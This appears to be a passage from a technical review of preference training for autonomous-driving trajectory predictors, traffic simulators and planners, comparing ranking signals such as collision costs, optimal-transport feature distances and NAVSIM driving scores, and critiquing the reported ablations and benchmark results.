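More candidates help when a model produces varied trajectories. With only six candidates, all six count towards SCR, so a scene with collisions can't drop out. Azevedo and colleagues therefore had QCNet produce 15 candidates, trained it on their rankings, and evaluated the six most probable. SCR fell by 64%, compared with 27% for six candidates. Part of this gain comes from colliding scenes falling out of the top six. That is a legitimate way to improve a predictor, but it depends on the model producing enough different behaviours.

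### Training without the margin

Azevedo and colleagues also trained QCNet with different margins, again with six candidates.

| γ | SCR | pSCR | Joint final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.64 | 2.86 | 1.366 m |
| 0 | 28.75 | 16.52 | 1.741 m |
| 2 | 9.87 | 2.07 | 1.373 m |
| 5 | 6.29 | 1.23 | 1.375 m |
| 7 | 5.92 | 0.81 | 1.401 m |
| 10 | 5.41 | 0.87 | 1.450 m |

Training without a margin made the model far worse. SCR rose by 233%, pSCR by 478% and the error by 27%. With a margin of γ = 2, SCR was still 14% higher than before training, although pSCR had fallen by 28%. The conference version of Azevedo and colleagues' paper recommends margins between 5 and 15.

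The formula alone doesn't explain the failure at γ = 0, because the loss still favours the higher-ranked candidate in every comparison, though less strongly once the order is right. Language models didn't fail in this way without the margin. When Meng and colleagues removed it, their models' length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 21.5% to 16.8% in one setting and from 32.1% to 30.9% in another. Both rates were still well above those before preference training.

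One possible explanation is that the margin replaces some of the restraint that a reference model would provide. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, argue that SimPO's fixed margin replaces the varying margin that the reference model supplies in DPO. They also found that training without a reference model, which works well on a fixed set of answers, often became unstable when a language model generated new answers during training. Azevedo and colleagues also train without a reference model, and their predictor generates new candidates throughout training.

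The comparison is imperfect, though, because Çağatan and Akgün's unstable runs used text summaries, a learned reward and a different training algorithm. They also warn that large margins can make over-optimisation worse when the learning rate is high, whereas on QCNet only the larger margins worked. The method appears to depend heavily on the margin, whose effect nobody has fully explained, so anyone applying the method to a new predictor would have to tune the margin again.

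### Which signal reduces the collisions?

One test in the paper removes the collision term from the ranking by setting λ = 0, which leaves only the average final distance from the recorded future as the preference cost. This hardly changed QCNet's results.

| Ranking | SCR | pSCR | Joint final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.64 | 2.86 | 1.366 m |
| Distance only (λ = 0) | 6.02 | 1.30 | 1.381 m |
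| Distance and collisions (λ = 1,000) | 6.29 | 1.23 | 1.375 m |

SCR was slightly lower and pSCR slightly higher without the collision term. The paper reports no repeated runs, so either difference could be due to chance. The Argoverse 2 validation set has about 25,000 scenes, or 150,000 candidates, and the difference in SCR corresponds to about 40 candidates.

Ranking candidates only by their distance from the recorded trajectories can plausibly reduce collisions, because the recorded road users almost never collided. The average error covers everyone in the scene, so a candidate scores well only if it gets all of them roughly right. In the junction example, if A went first in the log, the candidate in which A goes and B waits has the smallest error. Ranking it first teaches the model to combine those two trajectories, and this doesn't require measuring the gap between the cars. The recorded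 trajectories already contain much of the information that the collision check was meant to add.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with the content of the rankings. Changing γ from 0 to 5 altered SCR by a factor of more than four while the ranking rule stayed the same, so the training procedure itself clearly has large effects. Azevedo and colleagues don't report a run with randomly shuffled rankings, which would show how much of the improvement depends on the labels.

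They keep the collision term because it seems to preserve accuracy, but the evidence is weak. Their table for this test gives an error of 1.366 metres with λ = 1,000, identical to the model before training, while two other tables give 1.375 metres for the same settings. If the second figure is right, the collision term reduces the error by 6 millimetres. It would also be odd for a ranking based purely on distance to produce larger distance errors than one dominated by collisions, which is another reason to treat the difference as noise.

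These results come from one model on one dataset. The collision term might matter more for a predictor that produces more collisions, or where the recorded future is a poor guide. But it would be wrong to credit QCNet's improvement to the collision rule.

### Alternatives and missing tests

Azevedo and colleagues attribute most of the effect to new pairings. The trajectories also change shape, presumably because the scores and trajectories come from shared parts of the network, but the loss doesn't control how. *Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment* (2025) also learns from preferences between generated trajectories, but its loss depends on a formula computed from the trajectories, so training can correct their shape.

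If pairing is the main problem, a program could also solve it while the predictor is running, without preference training. *BEVTraj* (2025) builds joint scenes one road user at a time, penalizing improbable trajectories and those that stay close to the ones already chosen. This step takes time while the car is driving, whereas preference training adds no computation once finished. In the tests by Konstantinidis and colleagues, a marginal model that searched for the most probable combinations took 32 milliseconds per scene, about twice as long as the same network trained on whole scenes.

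In the comparison by Konstantinidis and colleagues, training on whole scenes barely changed the collision rate (0.93%, against 0.94% for the recombined forecasts) and slightly increased the error. Adding a network component that lets the candidates influence one another lowered the collision rate to 0.85% and the joint final error from 2.46 to 2.20 metres. The reduction in collisions is smaller than QCNet's after preference training, but accuracy improved, whereas preference training made QCNet less accurate. (Konstantinidis and colleagues count collisions per road user, so their rates are not comparable with SCR.) Azevedo and colleagues don't compare their method with a re-pairing step or a redesigned network, so it remains unclear when preference training is the better choice.

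The ranking and the collision measures both use the distance between vehicle centres, so a model could improve on both while its cars still overlapped. SCR also fell in the test without the collision term, which is somewhat reassuring because that ranking didn't measure the distance between road users. But the test doesn't show that collisions would fall if they were checked using the vehicles' real shapes.

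Azevedo and colleagues also did not connect any of the predictors to a planner. They motivate the work by the harm inconsistent predictions can do to planning, but all their results are open-loop comparisons with logged scenes. A planner also needs predictions that stay stable from one moment to the next. *Mode Collapse Happens* cites closed-loop tests in which this stability mattered to how well a planner drove, and proposes counting a prediction as consistent only if the most likely outcome changes at most once during an encounter. Pairing by score could work against this, since a small change in one car's scores can switch its partner from waiting to going. SCR and pSCR treat each moment separately, so they would not detect repeated changes in a predictor's output about who goes first.

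## Ranking simulated traffic by driving features instead of raw distance

Distance from the recorded future is an even cruder measure for a traffic simulator than for a predictor, because a simulator moves every road user for several seconds, and one small early difference can lead to a different scene that is just as realistic. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give the example of a simulated car in a dangerous situation. A distance score rewards the car for returning abruptly to the recorded path, even if a real driver would not do that.

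Tian and Goel, at UC Berkeley and Waymo, therefore compare how road users drive, using five features measured at every time step: whether the road user is in a collision, its distance from the road edge, its clearance to others, its control effort (roughly, how hard it accelerates or steers) and its speed. Their method, DPA-OMF, generates many simulations of a scene, known as rollouts, and ranks them by how closely their features match those in the recording.

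### Optimal transport

Comparing the features moment by moment would still penalise a car that does the right thing slightly late. Tian and Goel instead use optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to turn one collection into another. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. In DPA-OMF, the two piles are the moments of the simulation and those of the recording, and the distance between two moments is the difference between their features.

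Suppose a car in the log waits one second for a pedestrian, drives at 5 metres per second for three seconds, and then stops behind a queue. One simulated car does the same thing one second later. Another drives at a steady 3 metres per second. The table leaves out acceleration and uses speed as the only feature.

| Car | Speed in each second (m/s) | Average displacement error | Speed difference, second by second | Transport cost |
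|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0, 5, 5, 5, 0 | – | – | – |
| Late | 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 | 3.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Creeping | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.6 m | 2.4 m/s | 2.4 m/s |

Average displacement error (ADE) ranks the creeping car first, although that car moves onto the crossing while the pedestrian is still there. Transport ranks the late car first, with a transport distance of zero, because it spends two seconds standing and three seconds at 5 metres per second, just like the recorded car.

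The zero also shows a weakness of this kind of comparison, which tracks what happened but not in what order. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a "bag of states". Here, transport matched the late car's extra second at the crossing with the recorded car's second in the queue. Similarly, a car could run a red light, stop beyond it for as long as the recorded driver stopped before it, and still get a low cost. None of the five features covers traffic lights, so the score would worsen only if the car came close to other traffic or hit something.

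Zhu and colleagues mention allowing matches only between nearby moments as one remedy. Tian and Goel plot the matches and note that realistic simulations tend to match the recording at the same moments, though their distance measure doesn't require this.

### Calculating the distance

For one road user, the distance between a simulation and the recording is:

d = min<sub>μ</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>t′</sub> c(t, t′) μ(t, t′)

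Here c(t, t′) is the weighted difference between the features at moment t of the simulation and moment t′ of the recording. The plan μ specifies how much to move between each pair of moments, and every moment has the same total share. For each road user, the program finds the plan that minimizes the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the amount moved. It then adds up the minimum sums for all road users.

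The weights are 10 for collisions, 5 for distance from the road edge, 2 for clearance, and 1 each for control effort and speed. Tian and Goel don't give the units or scaling of the features, so the weights alone don't show how much a collision counts relative to other errors, such as a wrong speed. In their published example, a simulation close to the recorded behaviour has a distance of 0.38, and a partly similar one has a distance of 1.82. A third, in which a pedestrian walks into an oncoming vehicle, has a distance of 4.69.

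Position is not one of the features, so a car that takes a different turn from the recorded one can still get a small distance if it drives in a similar way. But the distance still compares each road user with its own recording. In the earlier junction example, car A drove through and car B waited. If B goes first in the simulation, A's speeds resemble B's recorded speeds and vice versa, so both cars get a large distance even though the scene is realistic. The new distance therefore penalizes differences in timing and route less than differences in who gives way.

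### From distances to training pairs

Tian and Goel start with a small MotionLM-style simulator with one million parameters, already trained to imitate Waymo's recordings. For each training scene, it generates 64 rollouts. The 16 closest to the recording become preferred examples and the 16 farthest become rejected ones, giving 16 pairs.

Leaving out the middle 32 avoids most near-ties, which weakened the full rankings in the previous section. It also discards half of the simulations, which is one reason Ahmadi and colleagues call the method sample-inefficient. Using fewer pairs to save computation can lower realism, as happened when training used one comparison for every two scenes.

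Unlike the trajectory predictors in the previous section, this simulator can compute the probability of a stored rollout, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive movements. The program can therefore rank the rollouts once, before preference training starts. Each rollout ξ gets a score that compares the model being trained, π, with the frozen reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>:

S(ξ) = α Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> ln(π(a<sub>t</sub>) / π<sub>ref</sub>(a<sub>t</sub>))

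The movements of all road users at step t are a<sub>t</sub>, and their probabilities depend on the scene and on all earlier movements. The constant α sets the scale, and a γ below 1 makes later movements count for less. For a preferred rollout w and a rejected rollout l, the loss is:

L = −ln(e<sup>S(w)</sup> / (e<sup>S(w)</sup> + e<sup>S(l)</sup>))

The loss falls when the preferred rollout gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. If γ is 1, this is the DPO loss from the previous section. (The paper prints "max" in front of the loss, but training has to minimise it.)

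### Waymo's realism score

The tests use the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, in which a simulator is given one second of traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Montali and colleagues define realism by how likely the recorded scene is under the simulator's output.

To estimate this for speed, a program sorts each road user's simulated speeds into 20 bins, pooling all time steps and all 32 rollouts. For each recorded speed, it finds the share of simulated speeds in the same bin, then takes the geometric mean of those shares. The total is a weighted sum over all features. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) describes the 2025 version, in which collisions and leaving the road have weights of 0.25 each. Eight other features, including speed, clearance and red-light violations, share the remaining half.

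The total lies between 0 and 1, but even a perfect copy of the recording doesn't reach 1. If a recorded car spends half its time in one speed bin and half in another, an exact copy gives each recorded speed a probability of 0.5, so the speed score is 0.5. Ahmadi and colleagues calculated that the recorded trajectories score 0.829. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator based on hand-written driving rules. Most competing simulators score within this narrow range, though scores from different papers are only roughly comparable because the benchmark's rules change from year to year.

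### Ranking by position and ranking by features

Tian and Goel compared ranking simulations by ADE with ranking them by transport distance. They also compared two ways of using the rankings, preference training and training the model to imitate the 32 best-ranked simulations.

| Training after the initial imitation | Realism | ADE of the best rollout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 1.398 m |
| Preferences ranked by ADE | 0.714 | 1.379 m |
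| Preferences ranked by features | 0.739 | 1.413 m |
| Imitating the best by ADE | 0.715 | 1.392 m |
| Imitating the best by features | 0.723 | 1.428 m |

Both uses of the ADE ranking brought the model closer to the recorded positions and made it less realistic by the benchmark's standard. The feature ranking had the opposite effects.

Most of the improvement came from driving on the road. The map part of the realism score rose from 0.815 to 0.867, while the part for interactions between road users rose only from 0.778 to 0.786 and the part for speed and acceleration hardly changed. (The paper lists the same three sub-scores for Trajeglish, another simulator, apparently by mistake. With the 2025 weights they add up to about 0.740, which fits the feature-ranked model's total but not the 0.721 given for Trajeglish.)

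The trained simulator still scored below larger ones. BehaviorGPT, with three million parameters, reached 0.747, and a 102-million-parameter version of SMART reached 0.761. Tian and Goel attribute the gap to their small starting model and expect larger gains from applying the method to stronger ones.

Imitating the best simulations barely helped, although they were chosen by the same transport distance. Tian and Goel found that this training also made the rejected simulations more likely. They suggest this happened because both groups come from the same model and have much in common. Preference training, by contrast, made the preferred simulations more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

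Imitation sometimes works better than preference training, however. In *VL-DPO*, which adapts a MotionLM planner, imitating the path that human raters liked best improved the rating-based score more than preference training alone did. Combining the two raised the score further, to 8.16, compared with 7.44 for preference training alone. Imitation probably helped more here because the path chosen by human raters gave the planner new information, whereas Tian and Goel's simulator was imitating its own output.

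### Which features matter

Tian and Goel also repeated the preference training with only one kind of feature at a time.

| Features used in the ranking | Realism | Interaction score | Map score | ADE of the best rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.721 | 0.778 | 0.815 | 1.398 m |
| Collision only | 0.724 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 1.527 m |
| Progress only | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.812 | 1.483 m |
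| Comfort only | 0.705 | 0.744 | 0.820 | 1.581 m |
| All | 0.739 | 0.786 | 0.867 | 1.413 m |

Ranking only by collisions improved realism slightly. Tian and Goel hypothesize that the starting model already drove reasonably well but took too little account of collisions. However, the score for speed and acceleration fell from 0.417 to 0.389. Ranking only by progress or comfort increased collisions, presumably because a simulation can match the recorded speeds or control effort well and still contain a crash.

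The paper doesn't report a run with the road-edge feature alone. Such a run would have been useful because the largest gain was in the map score, and penalising departures from the road might have produced much of that gain by itself.

These results also differ from those in the previous section, where removing the collision term hardly changed QCNet's collision rate. Final positions indirectly provide much more information about collisions than comfort alone does.

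### Recordings as the only good examples

A simpler way to make preference pairs is to treat every recording as preferred and every simulation as rejected, which requires no distance measure. Tian and Goel tested this method with the same number of pairs per scene.

| Pairs | Realism | Ranking accuracy | ADE of the best rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation against simulation | 0.739 | 0.84 | 1.413 m |
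| Recording against simulation | 0.720 | 0.52 | 1.539 m |

Ranking accuracy is how often the trained model gives the higher probability to the preferred simulation in a pair, so an accuracy of 0.52 is close to chance. The comparison favours the first method because the transport distance determines which simulation is preferred, and only the first method was trained on that distance. The difference in realism is therefore better evidence than the difference in ranking accuracy.

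Recordings make poor positive examples here because the model has already trained on them. It initially gives them a much higher probability than any simulation, and preference training mainly raised that probability further. This training did little to separate good simulations from bad ones, which is what matters when the simulator generates traffic.

Pairs of this kind also allow a shortcut. Tian and Goel trained a separate classifier to tell recordings from simulations, and it was right 83% of the time. But it relied heavily on smoothness, because human driving is smooth and the simulator's trajectories often zigzag. When they used it to compare two simulations, it gave a human-like but zigzagging one a 19% chance of being preferred, and gave 88% to a smooth one in which the traffic behaved unlike human drivers. Pairs of simulations from the same model avoid this shortcut because both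 sides have similar flaws.

For language models, other researchers have proposed training a second, better model on the recordings and using its output as the preferred examples. Tian and Goel object that this requires an extra model, whose output may not always be better.

### Overlap between the ranking and the benchmark

The benchmark's realism score also includes the five ranking features or similar ones. An improved score may therefore mean that the simulator has learned to drive more realistically, or only to match the features the benchmark measures.

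Tian and Goel reply that the two measures differ. The transport distance compares one simulation with the recording, while the realism score measures how likely the recording is, given all 32 simulations. If all 32 simulations are alike and only moderately resemble the recording, each may have an acceptable distance, but the group will score badly on realism because it gives the recorded behaviour little probability.

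The reply doesn't remove the problem, however. The two measures count much the same things, and both ignore the order of events, since the benchmark pools its values over time just as transport does. A stop after the red light instead of before it could therefore escape most of both measures. (The 2025 benchmark checks red lights directly, which helps in this case.)

The same overlap affects another test, in which Tian and Goel generated 128 simulations per scene, sorted them by one of the two distances, and measured the realism of successive groups of 32. Realism rose as ADE fell, but only up to a point, and it tracked the transport distance more closely and over a wider range. This supports using transport distance to improve the benchmark score, but a measure that shares the benchmark's features has a built-in advantage over one based on position.

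Comparing the distance with human judgement would have been an independent check, but Tian and Goel report only how long their human raters took, not whether the raters' choices agreed with the distance. They acknowledge that the relationship between the distance and human preference is not strictly monotonic, so people don't always prefer the simulation with the smaller distance.

### Later training of traffic simulators

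Later work casts doubt on the expectation that preference training would help stronger simulators more. Pei and colleagues applied DPO to a seven-million-parameter SMART model that had already received extra closed-loop training. Its realism fell from 0.7734 to 0.7682, and the ADE of its best rollout rose from 1.40 to 1.55 metres. They argue that learning from sampled rollouts can push a model towards mediocre behaviour. A strong simulator's rollouts may also differ too little for a ranking to be informative. The test shows that Tian and Goel's gain doesn't automatically carry over, but it doesn't refute their result, because it used 2% of the validation scenes and a different starting model.

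Pei and colleagues trained directly on the realism score instead. Their method rewards a simulation for scoring above 0.77 and penalises the model for drifting from its reference. In the same test, realism rose to 0.7740, a change too small to mean much by itself. After a further round of imitation, the full method reached 0.7858 on the official test, compared with 0.7846 for the established method of closed-loop imitation.

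Ahmadi and colleagues also train on the benchmark score, but give each rollout its own reward by removing it from the group and recalculating the group's realism. If realism falls, the removed rollout was helping and gets a positive reward. They compare these rewards with hand-written ones on about 8,800 scenes.

| Reward | Realism | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% |
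| Realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% |
| Collisions, off-road and ADE | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% |
| Collisions and off-road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% |

The reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road worked as intended, but it didn't improve realism, which fell slightly on the full validation set, from 0.7804 to 0.7786. A reward based on ADE alone had almost no effect on realism on that set (0.7801), which fits Tian and Goel's finding that closeness to the recorded positions is a poor target for a simulator.

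Training on the benchmark score gave the best benchmark score and reduced collisions almost as much as the dedicated reward did. But it leaves no independent measure of success. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a proxy and that its recent plateau may partly reflect flaws in the score.

Realism and safe behaviour can also move in opposite directions. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* presents CRAFT, which uses rules to label simulated movements as reasonable or abnormal and trains an evaluator on the labels. The evaluator then steers an unchanged simulator towards better movements as it runs. This reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8% and the share with a traffic violation from 36.5% to 26.6%. Applying the rules directly during simulation barely helped, because they usually detect a violation only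 after it has occurred. The evaluator flagged nearly half of abnormal behaviours at least a second in advance.

However, CRAFT's realism score dropped from 0.7647 to 0.7189. The paper attributes this to gaps in the logs. A recorded car may brake for an obstacle that the recording vehicle couldn't see, so a simulator learns to stop for no visible reason and scores higher on the benchmark for doing so. This is plausible, but the displacement errors suggest that the traffic also became less varied. The average error fell from 3.88 to 3.55 metres, while the error of the best rollout rose from 1.99 to 3.34 metres. The best rollout is now hardly better than the average one, so the rollouts must be nearly alike. CRAFT seems to have made the traffic safer partly by reducing this variety, which should lower a realism score.

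*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports a similar conflict without using preference pairs. Its self-play agents learned by driving among copies of themselves, with a little guidance from human data. They scored 0.725 for realism. A SMART model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer tasks.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses automatic preferences to make simulated traffic harder for the car under test, rather than more realistic. A program estimates the car's score against each candidate trajectory of another vehicle, and labels the trajectory that gives the car the lower score as preferred. A penalty for departing from ordinary traffic keeps the trajectories plausible. The program ranks new candidates as the car improves, because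 a manoeuvre that once caused a crash may no longer be difficult.

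## Ranking a car's own plans with a rule-based driving score

Because a planner chooses a path for a single car, a program can simulate the car driving along each candidate path through the logged scene and check what happens, as well as measure the candidate's distance from the recorded path. Planner developers commonly use the NAVSIM benchmark's driving score for this. The score accounts for vehicle size, fault and the edge of the road, all of which the preference cost of Azevedo and colleagues ignores.

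### How PDMS scores a plan

The PDM Score (PDMS) is named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that ranked its own proposals this way, according to *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark.

NAVSIM tests a four-second plan made from one logged moment. *BLUE* (2026) describes how a simulated controller steers the car along the planned path in steps of a tenth of a second while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The program scores this simulated drive rather than the planned path, so a plan with an impossibly sharp turn gets the score of the wider turn the car would actually make.

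Five checks, each with a result between 0 and 1, go into one formula:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Whether the car causes a collision |
| DAC, drivable-area compliance | Whether the car's whole outline stays on the drivable area |
| EP, ego progress | How far the car gets along its route |
| TTC, time to collision | Whether the car is ever about to hit something, judging by current movements |
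| C, comfort | Whether acceleration, jerk and turning stay within set limits |

Replayed cars can't brake for the tested car, so the collision check ignores some crashes that aren't the tested car's fault, such as those that happen while it is standing still. The progress score is the distance the tested car covers divided by the distance, or estimated distance, that the rule-based planner could safely cover in the same scene.

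NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a plan that fails either one outright scores 0. The other three checks form a weighted average, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. A plan that leaves the car standing for no reason makes no progress but passes every other check, so it scores (0 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.583. A second plan makes full progress but follows another car so closely that it fails the time-to-collision check. It scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 12, which is also 0.583. PDMS therefore ranks the two plans equally, although one holds up traffic and the other nearly causes a crash.

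Papers usually report the score on a scale of 0 to 100. On NAVSIM's standard test set, the recorded human drivers average 94.8. They pass both safety checks and the time-to-collision check throughout, and lose points almost entirely on progress, where they average 87.5.

### What EPDMS adds

The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, EPDMS, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives as:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC) / 16

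*DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains the four additions. DDC penalises driving in the wrong direction, and TLC penalises traffic-light violations. LK, for lane keeping, fails a car that stays too far from the centre of its lane for too long, except at junctions. EC, for extended comfort, fails a planner if its intended acceleration or jerk changes too much from one plan to the next. TLC, LK and EC come from *Hydra-MDP++* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used them to train a planner. The stationary and tailgating plans still tie under the new formula, each scoring 11/16, or 0.688.

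EPDMS also does not penalise some violations that PDMS does. *SafeDrive* (2026) notes that PDMS penalises a plan for breaking a rule even if the human driver in the log broke it too. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the recorded driver puts two wheels on the verge to get past, a plan that does the same would score 0 under PDMS. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a filter for such cases, which gives every plan full marks on a check if the human scored 0 on it in that scene.

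The filter doesn't account for how, or how badly, a plan broke the rule. In the lorry example, a plan that left the road on the opposite side and ended in a ditch would also get full marks for staying on the drivable area. The filter applies only when the human scored exactly 0. According to *PriorEye* (2026), the collision and direction checks can return one half, and a human score of one half doesn't exempt a plan from the check.

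### DriveDPO's combined target

DriveDPO (Shang et al., September 2025) uses PDMS in two training stages. Its planner chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 four-second paths, made by clustering human driving from the training logs. The model takes in camera images, laser scans, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command. It gives every path a probability, and the car follows the most probable one.

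The first stage of DriveDPO trains these probabilities towards a target that combines closeness to the human path with the score:

target probability ∝ exp(−0.1 × distance) × PDMS

The distance is measured from the human path. A path with a PDMS of 0 gets zero probability, however close it is to the human path. Halving PDMS lowers the target as much as adding about 6.9 to the distance, because exp(−0.69) is about one half.

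The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences over a path's eight points, so its units are not quite metres. A path that runs 1 metre to the side of the human's at every point has a distance of √8, or about 2.8. Ignoring differences in heading, halving PDMS counts against a path as much as running about 2.5 metres to the side for the whole four seconds.

The table shows how the target would divide the probability if the list held only four paths.

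| Path | Distance | PDMS | exp(−0.1 × distance) × PDMS | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the human's, but clips a parked car | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Close to the human's, but tailgates | 2 | 0.583 | 0.48 | 39% |
| Stays further back | 6 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 43% |
| Changes lane without any fault | 15 | 1 | 0.22 | 18% |

The target rules out the collision but gives the tailgating path nearly as much probability as the safer path behind it. It also gives the lane change some probability, although the lane change's distance is more than seven times that of the tailgating path.

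### Near misses as rejected examples

The second stage uses preference pairs. For each scene, the program draws 1,024 paths according to the model's current probabilities. The path with the highest target becomes the preferred example. The rejected example is the path nearest the human's among the drawn paths with a PDMS below 0.3, so it is unsafe but looks human. Training then combines the DPO loss described earlier with a penalty for drifting from the reference model and the loss from the first stage.

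Shang and colleagues argue that pairs are too easy if the rejected path is simply the one with the lowest target. *DriveSuprim*, by Yao, Li and colleagues, describes the same problem in planners that score thousands of candidates. Most candidates are obviously unsafe or impractical, and they dominate training, so the model gets little practice at telling a good path from a slightly different bad one.

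The threshold of 0.3 limits what a model can learn from the pairs. The stationary and tailgating plans both score 0.583, well above it, so nearly all rejected paths must collide with something or leave the road. The exceptions fail the time-to-collision check and also make little progress.

### What each part of DriveDPO contributed

Shang and colleagues trained several versions of the planner and tested them on NAVSIM.

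| Training | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both, with a separate prediction for each score | 97.8 | 96.0 | 81.6 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Both, in the combined target | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Combined target, then DPO rejecting the worst path | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
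| Combined target, then DPO rejecting the unsafe path nearest the preferred one | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| Combined target, then DPO rejecting the unsafe path nearest the human's | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

(The PDMS formula applies to single scenes, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against using it on averages. For the last row it would give 88.2 instead of 90.0. One reason is that a crash also sets progress to zero, so the averages count the same failure more than once.)

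The planner trained only on imitation left the road far more often than the other versions. Training on the rules alone fixed this, but the planner lost 4.7 points to collisions, compared with 2.1 for the combined target. Oddly, the planner trained only on PDMS got a lower PDMS than the one also trained to resemble human driving. Shang and colleagues attribute this to aggressive driving that comes from ignoring what the human intended, and the rules-only planner's higher progress score fits this explanation. Another possible reason is that many paths in a scene score almost equally well, and some of them are only just safe. A model that slightly misjudges the scene will sometimes pick a path that crashes, whereas paths near the human's probably leave more room for error.

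Preference training added at most 1.2 points. The paper's table shows that the near-miss methods gained 0.9 and 1.2 points over the model without DPO, while the simpler pairs gained 0.5, so near misses added only 0.4 or 0.7 points more. The paper's text mistakenly describes the 0.9 and 1.2 points as gains over the simpler pairs.

Most of that extra gain came from staying on the road and making progress. Rejecting the worst path had already raised the collision score to 98.4, but it reduced progress somewhat, perhaps because the planner became more cautious in general. Rejecting near misses avoided this reduction.

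Differences this small may not be reliable. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of their own planner on the same test set and found a gain of 1.5 points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.4 when they resampled the driving logs. The interval's width would differ for other planners, but Shang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, and without them a half-point difference between two ways of choosing pairs is weak evidence.

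They also tested DriveDPO in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. After training on Bench2Drive's own data, it reached a driving score of 62.02 and finished 30.6% of routes in time and without a violation. TCP, the best older planner in their comparison, scored 59.90 and 30.0%. They tested only the full system, so the result doesn't show whether preference training helped. DriveSuprim, the planner of Yao and colleagues, later scored 83.02 and finished 60% of the routes.

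DriveDPO's PDMS of 90.0 was the highest reported at the time for planners with a similar image network. Other planners have since scored higher, and Rao and colleagues reached 95.6 in November 2026, slightly above the human average. Yang and colleagues point out that NAVSIM scores are now so close that a small lead is hard to interpret.

### Good and bad labels without pairs

DriveDPO draws 1,024 paths per scene and learns preferences from only two of them. EMPlan, the planner in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (September 2026), labels paths individually as good or bad. It is trained with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method from language-model training that doesn't need preference pairs.

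For each candidate, a program computes a reward on a logarithmic scale:

R = 0.1 ln(imitation) + 0.5 ln(NC) + 0.5 ln(DAC) + ln((5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12)

It then keeps only the quarter of candidates nearest the human path, for much the same purpose as the near-miss rule in DriveDPO. Paths with a reward above −0.6 count as good, those below −1.0 count as bad, and those in between form a reference group. Training makes good paths more probable and bad paths less probable, relative to both the frozen starting model and the average change in the reference group.

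The cut-offs are fairly generous. For a plan that passes both safety checks and matches the human's path perfectly, −0.6 corresponds to a PDMS of 0.55. The tailgating plan, at 0.583, would count as good if its imitation score was above about 0.54. DriveDPO never rejects such a plan, and EMPlan might encourage it.

The second training stage raised EMPlan's PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6. This 1.3-point gain is close to DriveDPO's 1.2, although the two planners differ in many other ways. EMPlan was not tested with paired labels. KTO was also always combined with a second training signal, and changing only that signal shifted the result by 0.6 points. The experiment therefore shows that unpaired labels can work, but not that they work better than paired ones.

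### Several good plans for each scene

DriveDPO marks one path at a time as preferred, while Rao and colleagues search each scene in advance for several good alternatives. Their program smoothly bends the recorded path so it starts in the same place but ends further ahead, further back or to one side. It simulates and scores at least 3,072 of these variants per scene. A variant becomes a training target if its PDMS is at least 95, it passes the safety and comfort checks in full, and it differs from the other targets by at least 0.25 metres on average.

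The search produced 2.61 million targets in 95,998 scenes, or about 27 per scene. In 55% of the scenes, at least one target outscored the human driver. Across all scenes, the best target outscored the human by an average of 4.65 points. When the human scored below 95, the lost points nearly always came from progress alone, so the higher-scoring targets mostly gained their advantage by getting further in four seconds.

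The planner proposes 64 paths, and training matches each target to a different proposal, so more proposals get feedback than under the winner-takes-all rule. The failed variants train the part of the model that scores the proposals and picks one.

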